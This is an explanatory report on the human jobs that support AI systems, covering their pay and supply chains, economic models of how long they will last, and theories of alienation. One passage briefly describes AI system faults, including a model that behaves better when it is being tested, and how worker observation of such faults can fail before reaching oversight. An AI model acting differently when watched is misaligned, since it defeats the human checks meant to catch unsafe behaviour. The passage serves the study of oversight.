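# Human jobs that exist to support AI systems: what they cost workers and whether they help catch misbehaviour

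## The jobs and the people who do them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on a good deal of paid human labour. People label the pictures and text that models learn from, judge the models' answers, advise driverless cars that have stopped, and replace failed parts in data centres. Support work is paid human work that exists to keep an AI or autonomous system working and would end if the system no longer needed it. Economists ask whether these jobs will last, and psychologists and sociologists ask how they affect the people who hold them. These jobs also matter for safety, because support workers look at the raw behaviour of AI systems all day and might notice when something goes wrong.

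### Four kinds of support work

Data annotators label, rate, correct or write the material that developers use to train or test AI systems. For example, before a model can learn to write autopsy reports, people have to sort and annotate thousands of crime-scene photographs, according to *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Rojas's investigation for the news agency AFP. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, described zooming in on the wounds of dead people and tracing round them. Each photograph and its tracing make one training example. Most annotation is duller. The ten workers in China and Australia whom Yang interviewed for *An AI job boom?* (2026) mostly did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images for drones, self-driving cars and vending machines.

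Content moderators review posts, images or AI output and remove whatever breaks a rule. One former moderator, whose account appears in Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, read up to 700 sexually explicit and violent texts a day, which leaves about forty seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Raters of AI output do similar reading, but developers use their verdicts to train models. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes people who do this for Outlier, a platform belonging to the US data company Scale AI. One of them, in India, spent about five hours a day for three days checking and comparing two models' answers to the same prompt. Other workers do red teaming, which means they try to provoke harmful answers so that the developer can fix them. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025)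 classes red teaming as a way of verifying a system's output.

In remote assistance, a person advises a vehicle or robot that continues to control itself. For example, a driverless taxi may stop behind a delivery van because its software cannot tell whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic. The car sends a request to an operations centre, where an assistant looks through the car's cameras, answers that the van is parked, and may also mark a way round it. The car still steers and brakes itself, whereas in remote driving the person at the desk does both.

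Maintenance workers look after the hardware. A data centre technician might get a ticket for a server that has dropped out of a training run, find the rack, replace a failed memory module, test the server and put it back into service. Staff at a robotaxi depot charge the cars and wipe the cameras and laser sensors the software relies on. Robot repairers replace worn grippers and joints. Some robot jobs grew directly out of the work the robot took over. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) describes sanitation workers who have retrained to operate sewer-cleaning robots.

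### Where support work ends

A simple test of whether a job supports an AI system is whether the job would disappear if the system stopped needing help. An annotator's job would, because there would be nothing left to annotate. Many other people work with AI without doing support work. A lawyer who drafts contracts with a chatbot, for example, spends part of the day correcting it but would still have clients if it stopped making mistakes.

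The test only works alongside the first half of the definition, which covers the job's purpose. A taxi driver's job would also vanish if the car no longer needed a driver, but the driver is there to carry passengers and the car is a tool. The Indian sewer robot operators are a borderline case. An operator who steers the robot through the whole job is using a tool, as a digger driver does, but one who steps in when the robot jams while cleaning is doing support work.

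Job titles are a poor guide to who does support work. Ravindran and colleagues distinguish the task (a single describable unit of work), the job (the bundle of tasks one worker performs) and the occupation (a class of similar jobs across employers). The test for support work works best on tasks. In one of their cases, bookkeeping, software increasingly reads the invoices and classifies the ledger entries, and the human mostly checks the results. That bookkeeper has moved towards support work without a change of title. A single title can also cover several kinds of work. According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), people with contracts as "customer service representatives" may be annotating data, moderating content and helping customers all at once.

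Social media moderators are harder to classify because they protect users and also keep a system running. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* describes moderation as a joint effort in which people train the algorithms, verify their performance and intervene when they fall short. If the algorithm became good enough to need none of this, the labelling and spot checks would end, and so would the queue of posts it could not classify. Someone would still have to hear users' appeals and decide the rules for new kinds of abuse. By this test, only part of a moderator's job is support work, but it is the larger part for front-line moderators who spend their shifts working through the queue.

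Platforms employed content moderators before they had capable algorithms, and the occupation's purpose has always been to protect users. That history matters less in deciding whether a moderator hired today supports AI, if the job is to review what an algorithm passes on and the moderator's decisions then help train its next version.

### From AI company to worker

AI companies rarely hire annotators and moderators directly. They buy the work from intermediaries. Some are outsourcers, which employ the workers. Others are crowdwork platforms, websites where people pick up tasks as independent contractors and may be paid nothing if the client rejects the result. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva (2026) identified at least 30 intermediaries used by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon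 appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva relied on public material, so the true number is probably higher. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used.

Outlier gives its clients and projects code names, such as Jellyfish Rubrics. AlgorithmWatch found that most Outlier workers do not know who the client is and are not allowed to discuss their suspicions. Yang's interviewees often could not tell which company they were labelling for, or whether a person or an AI agent was marking their work.

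The AI company has most of the bargaining power because it keeps several suppliers, while a supplier may depend on a single client for 14 to 48 per cent of its revenue. Silva gives the example of Appen, an outsourcer whose workers helped to train the Google model now called Gemini. Google accounted for about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it announced the end of their contract in 2024. A year earlier, US workers on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said that it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. Appen cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees, and Silva could not establish how many contractors also lost work. The timing does not prove that the pay rise led Google to end the contract, but the decision clearly affected many people Google had never hired.

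In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI. Google, reportedly the source of about a fifth of Scale's income, said it would cut ties. A month later Scale announced that it would lay off 200 employees and stop working with 500 subcontractors. Scale maintains that no evidence links Meta's investment to the earnings or opportunities of Scale's contributors.

Brookings argues that this kind of subcontracting obstructs accountability, which seems right. When workers at GlobalLogic, another outsourcer on Gemini, complained about their conditions, a Google spokesman told AFP that GlobalLogic was responsible "as the employer".

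Pay varies enormously along the same chain. As models improved, developers began to need people who could judge answers in chemistry or in less common languages. Rojas reports that Outlier has listed work for experts in biology and in Malay at $30 to $50 an hour. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data from home in Medellín, earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Yang reports a wider range, from A$6 a day or less for general labelling to A$400–800 an hour for specialists in rich countries. Those top rates are rare, and ten interviews are too few to show what is typical.

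The form of payment matters as well as the amount. A labeller paid by the piece earns less per hour when a task takes longer than expected. Hourly pay should shift that loss to the client, but it does not always. After three months, one British rater at Outlier on $15 an hour had put in 36 paid hours and 12 unpaid hours of training, which works out at about $11 an hour. Experts tend to have other work, so they lose less by leaving a bad project. They can also catch mistakes that a generalist would miss, such as a plausible but wrong step in a chemical synthesis.

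### How many people do this work

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who do these jobs. The figure cited most often, 154 to 435 million, is a World Bank estimate of how many people do online gig work of any kind, including software development, design and translation (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Working without Borders*). The lower number is based on web scraping and website traffic. The upper number comes from a survey in 17 countries and includes people for whom gig work is a secondary or marginal activity. Raconteur's *Millions of cloud workers upon which AI depends*, for example, presents the 435 million as the hidden workforce behind generative AI.

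A follow-up World Bank note, *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, covers only microwork, meaning online tasks that take seconds or minutes. It puts the number of microworkers at 156.4 million, of whom about 72 million do no other online gig work. This is still not a count of data workers, since microwork includes filling in surveys, solving captcha puzzles and liking a brand's posts.

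The number of registered accounts is no better a measure. *How many online workers are there in the world?* estimates that online labour platforms hold 163 million freelancer profiles, but that only about 14 million of those had ever obtained work and 3.3 million (2 per cent) had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. Amazon advertises a pool of more than 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk, its crowdwork platform, which may also overstate how many people actually work there.

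The best national estimate for annotation itself covers the United States. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that the US industry provided nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" and 9,000 full-time jobs in 2024. Scale AI commissioned the study, and the number of earning opportunities may exceed the number of people, since one annotator can work for several platforms (Fuentes works for five). Scale AI's own summary, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), refers to "tens of thousands of people", which may well be closer to the number of workers.

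There is a large gap in the data on workers in China. The government has run annotation pilots in seven cities, and MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026) reports that the total will rise to 39, so any headcount from the original seven will soon be badly out of date. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) gives an idea of the output, but the number of datasets doesn't show how many people work on them.

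Revenue forecasts are also inconclusive. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* cites a forecast that the world market will reach $17.1 billion by 2030, while Silva cites one that puts it at $10.2 billion in 2034. The forecasters presumably define the industry differently.

AlgorithmWatch puts the number of people training AI in the hundreds of thousands, and Rojas writes of millions in data work more broadly. Both are possible, and hundreds of thousands looks like a safe minimum. Many of these people work part-time. The typical microworker in the World Bank's note works less than ten hours a week. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) says that underpaid platform workers do most of the labour that AI requires, which may be right but is impossible to check without a count. Published figures for remote assistance and maintenance tend to cover single operators, such as the robotaxi company Waymo,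 and do not show how many people do these jobs overall.

### Welfare costs, faults and wrongs

The welfare cost of a job is the harm to a worker's health, autonomy, sense of purpose or security that the pay does not make up for. A diver who accepts danger for a high wage may be better off overall, whereas a moderator on low pay who develops panic attacks is not. The same task can also affect two people differently. A salaried teacher who rates chatbot answers in the evening loses little when the tasks run out, but someone who relies on that work to pay the rent loses security. Damage to autonomy and purpose, which an older literature calls alienation, is harder to value in money than a back injury.

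Support workers may come across two kinds of problem. A system fault occurs when an AI system acts unsafely, deceptively or against its operators' intentions, for example when a chatbot explains how to poison someone or a robotaxi pulls into the path of a fire engine. A company wrong is unlawful or harmful conduct by the firm that builds or runs the system, such as misuse of private data. An annotator who finds a stranger's bedroom photographs in the day's batch has probably come across a company wrong, even if the model is working as intended. Sometimes both occur together, as when a firm releases a product it knows has a dangerous fault.

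Workers' success in spotting the bedroom photographs doesn't mean they will spot a model that behaves better when it is being tested. Ordinary decency is enough to see that the photographs should not be there, but noticing the change in a model's behaviour would require comparing many transcripts, which a rater who handles one prompt at a time never gets to do.

Before an observation of either sort does any good, it must pass four steps. A worker has to see the problem, recognise it as one and report it, and then somebody with the power to change things has to act. Support work can fail at each step:

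- **Seen.** A remote assistant sees the moments when a car requests help. If the software misreads a street without registering any doubt, it sends no request.
- **Recognised.** A red teamer's task is to draw out harmful answers, so a truly alarming one can look like a good day's work.
- **Reported.** A worker who knows the client only by a code name can tell the platform and nobody else. The worker needs a reporting channel, a route by which the observation reaches someone able to act on it.
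- **Acted on.** An outsourcer that earns a third of its revenue from one client has reason to hesitate before passing on bad news.

Each step depends on the one before, so their probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each step succeeded 80 per cent of the time, about 41 per cent of problems would end in action. If the success rate for reporting fell to 10 per cent, the overall figure would drop to about 5 per cent, and training workers to recognise every fault they saw would only raise it to about 6 per cent.

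## Economic models of whether these jobs last

Support workers can report faults only while companies still need their work, and economists disagree about how long that will be. In some models, human upkeep of AI becomes a permanent part of the economy, while in others it ends once machines can manage alone. The models differ mostly because of what they assume about AI's ability to maintain itself.

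### Why AI might always need upkeep

*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that the work will last. It argues that human data work, which many people see as the last mile before full automation, will never end because an AI system's abilities become outdated as the world changes. For example, a guide for scoring a chatbot's answers about tax may stop working when the developer releases a new version of the model, when users start asking about a new kind of income, or when the law changes. Somebody then has to revise the guide and score a new set of answers.

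In their model, everyone works either in ordinary production or in human data work, a broad category that includes auditing and handling exceptions as well as labelling. Data workers build up a stock of AI capability, and that stock makes ordinary workers more productive. The model uses these symbols:

- s is the share of the workforce in human data work, which leaves 1 − s in ordinary production.
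- k is the stock of AI capability.
- δ (delta) is the fraction of that stock that wears out each year.
- γ (gamma) is the strength of the link between capability and output. If γ is 0.05, a 10 per cent rise in capability raises output by about 0.5 per cent.
- α (alpha) is the weight of capital, such as buildings and machines, in production. Labour has the remaining weight, 1 − α.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people mark down future income.

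Total output is

Y = A × k^γ × K^α × (1 − s)^(1 − α)

where A is a constant and K is the amount of capital, which stays fixed.

In the long run the stock of capability is constant, so data workers must replace exactly what wears out. If the whole workforce counts as one unit of labour, and η (eta) is the capability that one unit builds in a year, then ηs = δk, so k = ηs/δ.

Ordinary workers earn what one more unit of their labour would add to output, which is (1 − α)Y / (1 − s).

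Data workers earn the value of the capability they build. An extra unit of capability adds γY/k to output each year. That gain shrinks at rate δ as the capability wears out, and people discount it at rate r, so its present value is γY / (k(r + δ)). A unit of data labour builds η units of capability, so it earns η times that amount. Substituting ηs/δ for k gives a data wage of γδY / (s(r + δ)), which does not depend on η.

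Workers can move freely between the two kinds of work, so the wages must be equal:

γδ / (s(r + δ)) = (1 − α) / (1 − s)

Solving for s gives the long-run share of the workforce in human data work:

s* = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

For example, if α = 1/3, r = 0.05, δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, then γδ is 0.01 and (1 − α)(r + δ) is about 0.167. The share is 0.01/0.177, or about 5.7 per cent. The share stays above zero as long as some capability wears out each year.

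Particular jobs can disappear even if data workers remain a lasting share of the workforce. In a fuller version of the model, labour moves from tasks that AI already handles well to new ones. Someone who draws boxes around products for vending machines could lose that work even if the total number of data workers stayed the same.

### How firm the estimate is

Ansari and colleagues estimate the long-run share at 5 to 7 per cent. They chose a plausible range of values for each symbol, drew 200,000 random combinations and calculated the share for each. The average was 5.85 per cent, and the middle 80 per cent of results lay between 3.1 and 8.5 per cent. This spread reflects the ranges they chose, since they did not measure γ or δ.

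The forecast depends most on γ, the authors' guess about how much output rises as AI improves. In the example above, moving γ across their range, from 0.02 to 0.08, changes the share from 2.3 to 8.8 per cent, while moving δ across its range, from 0.08 to 0.25, changes it only from 4.4 to 5.9 per cent. The authors call their guess conservative and calculate that raising the upper limit of γ to 0.12 would bring the average to about 8 per cent.

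In the United States, where about 160 million people work, even 6 per cent would mean nearly ten million data workers. Oxford Economics estimated that the US annotation industry provided about 200,000 earning opportunities in 2024. Ansari and colleagues count more kinds of work than annotation, but their forecast still requires a great deal of growth.

Ansari and two of the three co-authors work for micro1, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers. According to micro1's page for the paper, Ansari is its founder and chief executive, and the other two are its chief economist and a member of its technical staff. The fourth author is at Harvard. A month before the paper, Ansari (2026) made a bolder forecast in *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market*. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that micro1's annualised revenue rose from $125 million at the end of 2025 to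 $1 billion in October 2026. Demand for expert data is clearly strong at the moment, although some of micro1's growth may have come from clients leaving rivals such as Scale AI.

The authors' interest is a reason to be more careful about the parts of the model they chose, especially the assumption that only people can do the upkeep. It doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can check.

### If AI can do its own upkeep

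In the model, only human labour rebuilds capability. Ansari acknowledges this in the trillion-dollar forecast, which is based on the assumption that frontier AI cannot teach itself without human data.

The result also comes partly from the output equation. If k falls to zero, so does output, which implies that an economy without AI could make nothing. The first data worker is therefore infinitely valuable in the model, so some people must always do the work. But real economies produced goods before AI and presumably could do so again without it.

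Suppose instead that AI systems do some of the upkeep, and that each year they add as much capability as a fraction m of the workforce would. The stock then settles at k = η(s + m)/δ. Setting the wages equal as before, with the same illustrative numbers, gives

s = (0.06 − m) / 1.06

With no machine upkeep, the human share is the original 5.7 per cent. If machines do as much upkeep as 3 per cent of the workforce could, the human share falls to 2.8 per cent. At 6 per cent it reaches zero, even though a fifth of all capability still wears out every year.

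The human share falls more slowly if AI repairs a fixed proportion of its own wear. Repairing half the wear has the same effect as cutting δ from 0.2 to 0.1. The share then drops only to 4.8 per cent, because what people build lasts longer and is worth more. If AI can repair all its wear, the share is again zero.

Machines can plausibly do some of this work already, and AI agents may have graded some of the labels that Yang's interviewees produced. People may keep the work of deciding what they want. If a company changes its policy on medical advice, AI can't work out the new policy from the old one. But a small team, far less than 6 per cent of the workforce, can make that decision.

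Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, make the opposite assumptions, that data never wears out and that machines add to it by working, as self-driving cars do on every trip. They suggest that hired labelling may be only a "cold start" problem. If a delivery robot needs 1,000 recorded deliveries before it can complete one, people have to make those recordings, but afterwards the robot's own deliveries supply the data and the people are no longer needed.

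Other human work may last much longer in this model. Under some conditions machines eventually do every task, but the share left to people declines as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share halves between year 10 and year 20, it halves again by year 40. This delay doesn't help the cold-start workers, because their job ends when the machine begins to produce.

The two papers differ over whether tasks change. Farboodi and colleagues treat each task as fixed, which is why old data stays useful. If tasks keep changing, each change causes a small cold start and human data work keeps returning in bursts, which would make it an insecure way to earn a living. Such bursts seem more likely than either a steady 6 per cent or a complete end to the work, at least until AI can handle the cold starts too.

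### Pay for unpleasant work

The equal-wage step in *No Last Mile* does not allow for a welfare cost, because it has people move between two jobs until the pay matches, which they would do only if they disliked both equally. Economists usually account for unpleasant work with compensating pay differences, meaning that a job that is worse in other respects has to pay more or too few people will take it. Adam Smith's example was the public executioner, who earned more for the amount of work done than people in any common trade.

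It is easy to add a pay difference to the model. If data work has to pay 20 per cent more than ordinary work, the share becomes

s = γδ / (γδ + 1.2(1 − α)(r + δ))

and the illustrative figure falls from 5.7 to 4.8 per cent. Fewer people do the work, but the extra pay makes up for what it takes from them. A full premium would therefore reduce the welfare cost to zero.

Workers may never receive the premium, for several reasons. A new moderator may not know that the job will cause nightmares. A labeller with no other source of income can't hold out for more money. Employers also can't see how much each worker minds a task. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) addresses this kind of hidden preference, and treats the least that workers will accept as the value they were used to getting under the old division of tasks. If that is right, a company could hire someone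 from one bad job into another without paying much of a premium.

Wage records alone won't show whether workers are fairly compensated. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that two jobs can have the same hourly wage and paid hours but differ in their mix of tasks and in the total time people actually work. Some people also accept lower pay for work they find meaningful. The low pay of many moderators suggests that they get no premium, but their pay should be compared with what the same people could earn elsewhere.

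### When computing sets the wage

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what would happen if AI could do every kind of work, given enough computing power. Restrepo calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI) and assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

The model divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, meaning that output cannot keep rising unless there is more of this work or its price soars. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work is work the economy doesn't need more of to keep growing, which may include hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

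In this model, machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people could repair servers, for example, the fixed supply of repairers would limit growth as the number of servers rose a hundredfold. It would then be worth moving some computing power into repairs, including control of the repair machines. Supplementary work does not limit growth in the same way, so some of it may stay human.

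The cost of computing also limits pay. Suppose the computing and energy needed to replace one hour of a technician's work cost $12. An employer would not pay the technician more than $12 an hour, however rich the economy became. People who do supplementary work that employers have not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise employers would automate the work. As computing power grows, labour's share of national income approaches zero.

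Total wages still end up at least as high as they were before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they can earn more outside the zone, AGI has made them better off. The argument applies to workers as a whole, so some people could still end up worse off.

Data centre maintenance looks like bottleneck work, so Restrepo's model implies that machines will eventually do it. Annotation is harder to place because the model assumes that AI systems work without human input or guidance, so they don't need anyone to label data for them. A person might still do it if that were cheaper than using the computing power. Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, assume that AI will go on needing people. Restrepo also has a connection to the industry, as a member of the AI company Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

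The transition to this end state could be rough for specialists. If the pace of progress in AI's abilities limits automation, pay for a skill can stay high until AI can do every task that requires it, then drop suddenly to the cost of computing. Experts who earn hundreds of dollars an hour judging AI output may be in this position. If a shortage of computing limits automation instead, pay changes more gradually.

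Restrepo predicts that labour's share will fall to zero, but only once computing power vastly exceeds what people can supply. Although comparing brains with chips is very crude, Restrepo's figures suggest that this may be a long way off. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, so eight billion brains would still outdo the computers by a factor of at least 80,000.

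In *Discussion*, a published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all, whereas today's workers would start from partial automation. Their wages could fall during the move to full automation, particularly if machines took over their most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power that workers no longer received the value of what they produced.

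They also question the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling computing and labour doubles output. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth even if labour did not. Richer people may also want creative or challenging work for its own sake, which full automation would take away unless AI offered some substitute.

Thompson and colleagues' other main criticism is that Restrepo treats the growth of computing as given. Improvements in chips have slowed, and many tasks still cost far more to do with AI than with people. They cite a 2024 study of computer vision, which estimated that human labour would stay cheaper for decades on many tasks that machines could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If that held beyond computer vision, much data and maintenance work would be safe for a long time.

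That estimate may be too slow for language models, because their costs can fall fast even when chips improve slowly. Thompson and colleagues also report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware gave a 45-fold gain.

### How tasks fit together

A job's future depends partly on how its tasks affect one another. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

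Suppose a worker has one day for two tasks, the quality of each task equals the fraction of the day spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Splitting the day equally gives an output of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at quality 0.5, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, which raises that task's quality to 1 and output to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Output doubles even though the machine is no better at its task than the worker was. A machine with a quality of only 0.3 would still raise output from 0.25 to 0.3.

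A data centre technician might benefit in this way if software diagnosed faults and left more time for careful repairs. The technician would then produce more, so their pay might also rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that simply adding up the tasks AI can do overstates how many people will lose their jobs.

But the gain may not last. If machines do both tasks at quality 0.5, output is 0.25, and keeping the worker on one task raises it to 0.5, a gain of 0.25. At quality 0.9, two machines produce 0.81 and the worker with one machine produces 0.9, so the worker adds only 0.09. In general, the worker adds q − q², where q is the quality of the machines. This amount is largest when q is 0.5 and falls to zero as q approaches 1.

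Whether a job lasts also depends on how many tasks it involves. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay that applies the O-ring model, gives the example of a firm that could spend $10 million on automating one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to pay the worker. If the task is the only one left, the firm saves the whole wage and has a much stronger reason to spend the money. The essay therefore argues that lorry drivers are more at risk than management consultants, even though AI can already help with more of a consultant's tasks.

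By this reasoning, general annotators are in a weak position. A technician's job combines several tasks, but a pieceworker may only draw boxes, and would have no other task to concentrate on once a machine can draw them. Crowdwork platforms make this worse by cutting jobs into the smallest possible pieces. Even where productivity rises, an AI company that can play suppliers off against each other may keep most of the gain.

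Demand affects how many people keep their jobs. In the essay's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs. If the lower price makes customers want far more than a hundred a day, the firm hires more workers. Similarly, better tools for data annotators could increase employment if developers respond by buying many more labels. Developers' spending on expert data suggests that demand is growing for now, but demand could fall quickly once extra labels stop improving the models.

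Firms can also divide the remaining work in new ways. In the model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a senior job can survive while the less expert job that included the automated task disappears. For example, an outsourcer might keep the reviewers who settle difficult cases and use software to replace the labellers who sent them those cases.

### Whether the remaining work is expert

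Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks machines remove. If machines remove the easy tasks, the rest of the job requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and those who can earn more. If machines remove the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

In the United States, computers took over different parts of two clerical jobs. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with the problems that needed judgement. For inventory clerks, it took over the record-keeping and price calculations and left the counting and stocking.

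| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson find that, across 303 occupations, inflation-adjusted wages rise by 18 per cent when an occupation's expertise requirement rises by one standard deviation. Employment tends to move in the opposite direction from wages.

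Autor and Thompson measure expertise by how rare and specialised the words in a task description are, which gives some odd results. In their lecture slides, singing with or without accompaniment scores 11.25, while monitoring the arrival, refuelling and departure of aircraft scores only 4.15. Such errors should matter less when averaged over hundreds of occupations. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason, which is that employers needed fewer once each clerk could do more.

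Support work could follow either pattern. If AI takes over simple labelling and people are left to judge work in chemistry or law, annotation jobs will become fewer and better paid, as accounting clerks' jobs did. The high pay rates for specialists suggest that this is happening in part of the industry. Data centre maintenance could instead follow the pattern of inventory clerks, if software finds every fault and technicians only swap the parts it identifies. The same could happen to remote assistants if software comes to suggest the answers and they only approve them.

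Autor and Thompson note that new expertise usually benefits different workers from those whose skills have lost their value. A Kenyan labeller who has spent years tracing objects can't take up a $50-an-hour biology task without a biology education. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that each worker must do all the tasks in an occupation, which isn't true on a crowdwork platform. There, some workers can keep doing simple, badly paid tasks while specialists do the difficult ones on a separate project.

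The type of work that remains also affects the chance of catching a fault. Specialists may recognise more of the faults in the answers they read, but a few specialists will read far fewer answers than a large workforce of general raters, and faults in unread answers will go unnoticed.

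## Alienation and meaningful work: theories and experiments

People may read a model's answers more carefully if they see a point in doing so. Economists usually take a job's unpleasantness as given and ask how much pay would make up for it. Sociologists and psychologists have tried to explain what makes work feel pointless. They disagree about whether the cause is who owns the work, how tasks are divided, or how managers treat people.

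### Marx and the later measures

Marx, in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, argued that wage labour separates workers from four things:

- **The product.** What workers make belongs to someone else and can become a power over them. A labeller's boxes, for example, may train the software that replaces the labeller.
- **The activity.** Workers carry out someone else's plans, so they feel at home only when they are not working.
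- **Their human nature.** Marx thought that free, conscious activity sets people apart from animals. Someone who works only to pay for food and rent has turned that activity into a means of survival.
- **Other people.** If the work and its product don't belong to the worker, they belong to another person, whom the worker faces as a master. Workers also come to see each other only as workers, as when crowdworkers who have never met compete for the same batch of tasks.

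Marx traced all four forms of alienation to private property and wage labour, so even a cheerful and well-paid annotator would count as alienated. This makes the theory hard to test with a survey, because no answer about how people feel could disprove it.

*On The Meaning of Alienation* (Seeman, 1959) separated five meanings of the word, which made the idea easier to measure. Powerlessness is the expectation that nothing you do will affect the outcome, as when a labeller believes that appeals against rejected work never succeed. Meaninglessness is not understanding what the work is for. Normlessness is the belief that people have to break the rules to succeed, for example by pasting in a chatbot's answers to make a piece rate worthwhile. Isolation is a lack of shared values or fellowship, and self-estrangement is working only for outside rewards such as pay.

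In *Alienation and freedom*, Blauner (1964) used all of these except normlessness to compare printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical operators. According to *Measuring Detachment and Discontent*, a history of this research, Blauner concluded that alienation came from breaking factory work into fragments, and that full automation could give workers back their control and sense of purpose. A chemical operator who watches over a whole process has more control over the day than someone who bolts on the same part every minute. AI seems to be creating jobs of both kinds. A robot repair technician resembles the chemical operator, while someone paid by the piece to draw boxes is more like the car worker.

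Kohn's *Occupational structure and alienation* (1976) suggests that Marx put too much weight on ownership. People with little control over how they did their work felt more alienated, and control mattered more than owning the business or ranking high in it. If the same is true of annotation, more control could make a labeller's work a good deal better even if the AI company still owned the model.

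Seeman (1967), in *On the Personal Consequences of Alienation in Work*, tested whether the effects of industrial work spill over into the rest of life, as its critics have often assumed. In a random sample of working men in a Swedish community, those with unrewarding work showed little sign of the expected hostility to other groups or withdrawal from politics. A dull job can still be bad for the person doing it without having these wider effects.

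### Scoring two jobs

In 1976 the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham published a formula for how motivating a job is, as part of their job characteristics model. It combines ratings of five features, each on a scale from 1 to 7:

motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

The table applies the formula to two jobs, using ratings made up for illustration. The labeller draws boxes on one image after another and learns only whether the client has accepted the batch. The technician traces a fault in a warehouse robot's arm, replaces a joint and sees whether the arm now moves properly.

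| Feature | Piece-rate labeller | Robot repair technician |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety: the range of skills the job uses | 2 | 6 |
| Task identity: whether the worker completes a whole piece of work | 1 | 6 |
| Task significance: how much the work affects other people | 3 | 3 |
| Autonomy: freedom to decide how and when to work | 2 | 5 |
| Feedback: how clearly the results show whether the work went well | 2 | 6 |
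| **Motivating potential (maximum 343)** | **8** | **150** |

The technician's score is nearly 19 times the labeller's, mostly because the formula multiplies ratings. If it added the five ratings instead, the technician would have 26 points and the labeller 10. So the order of the two jobs is more believable than the size of the gap.

The formula also predicts that telling people their work matters won't help much if the rest of the job stays the same. Suppose the labeller learns that the boxes help cars avoid pedestrians, and the rating for significance rises from 3 to 6. The score rises only from 8 to 12. Raising both autonomy and feedback from 2 to 4 would instead take it from 8 to 32, even if the labeller never found out what the boxes were for.

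The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy (a sense of acting by choice), competence (a sense of being good at what they do) and relatedness (a sense of connection to others). When work meets these needs, people are more likely to find it interesting in itself, which the theory calls intrinsic motivation. When it doesn't, they may do it only for the money. *Paintings, Not Noise* (Knaeble, Nadj and Maedche, 2024) applies the theory to labelling.

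The technician's job would probably also rate better under this theory, because the technician solves problems and sees the results. A platform labeller can choose when to log on but has to follow the client's instructions for every box, and a rejection without a reason doesn't help the labeller improve.

The theories disagree about some other cases. A technician who works alone every night could still score 150 on Hackman and Oldham's formula, because the formula doesn't include contact with other people. Under self-determination theory, the loneliness would be a serious defect, and a labeller in a friendly office might be better off in that respect. The two theories also define autonomy slightly differently, as discretion in Hackman and Oldham's theory and as a feeling of acting by choice in self-determination theory. A technician who follows a strict safety checklist has little discretion,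 but may still feel that they are acting by choice if they agree with the checklist.

Both differ from Marx on ownership. If a group of labellers formed a cooperative and sold their own datasets, but kept drawing the same boxes to the same instructions, they would be less alienated from their product in Marx's sense, though their score on the formula might not change. The technician scores 150 but is still alienated in Marx's sense, because the job is repairing someone else's robot for a wage.

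### Graeber and the reply to him

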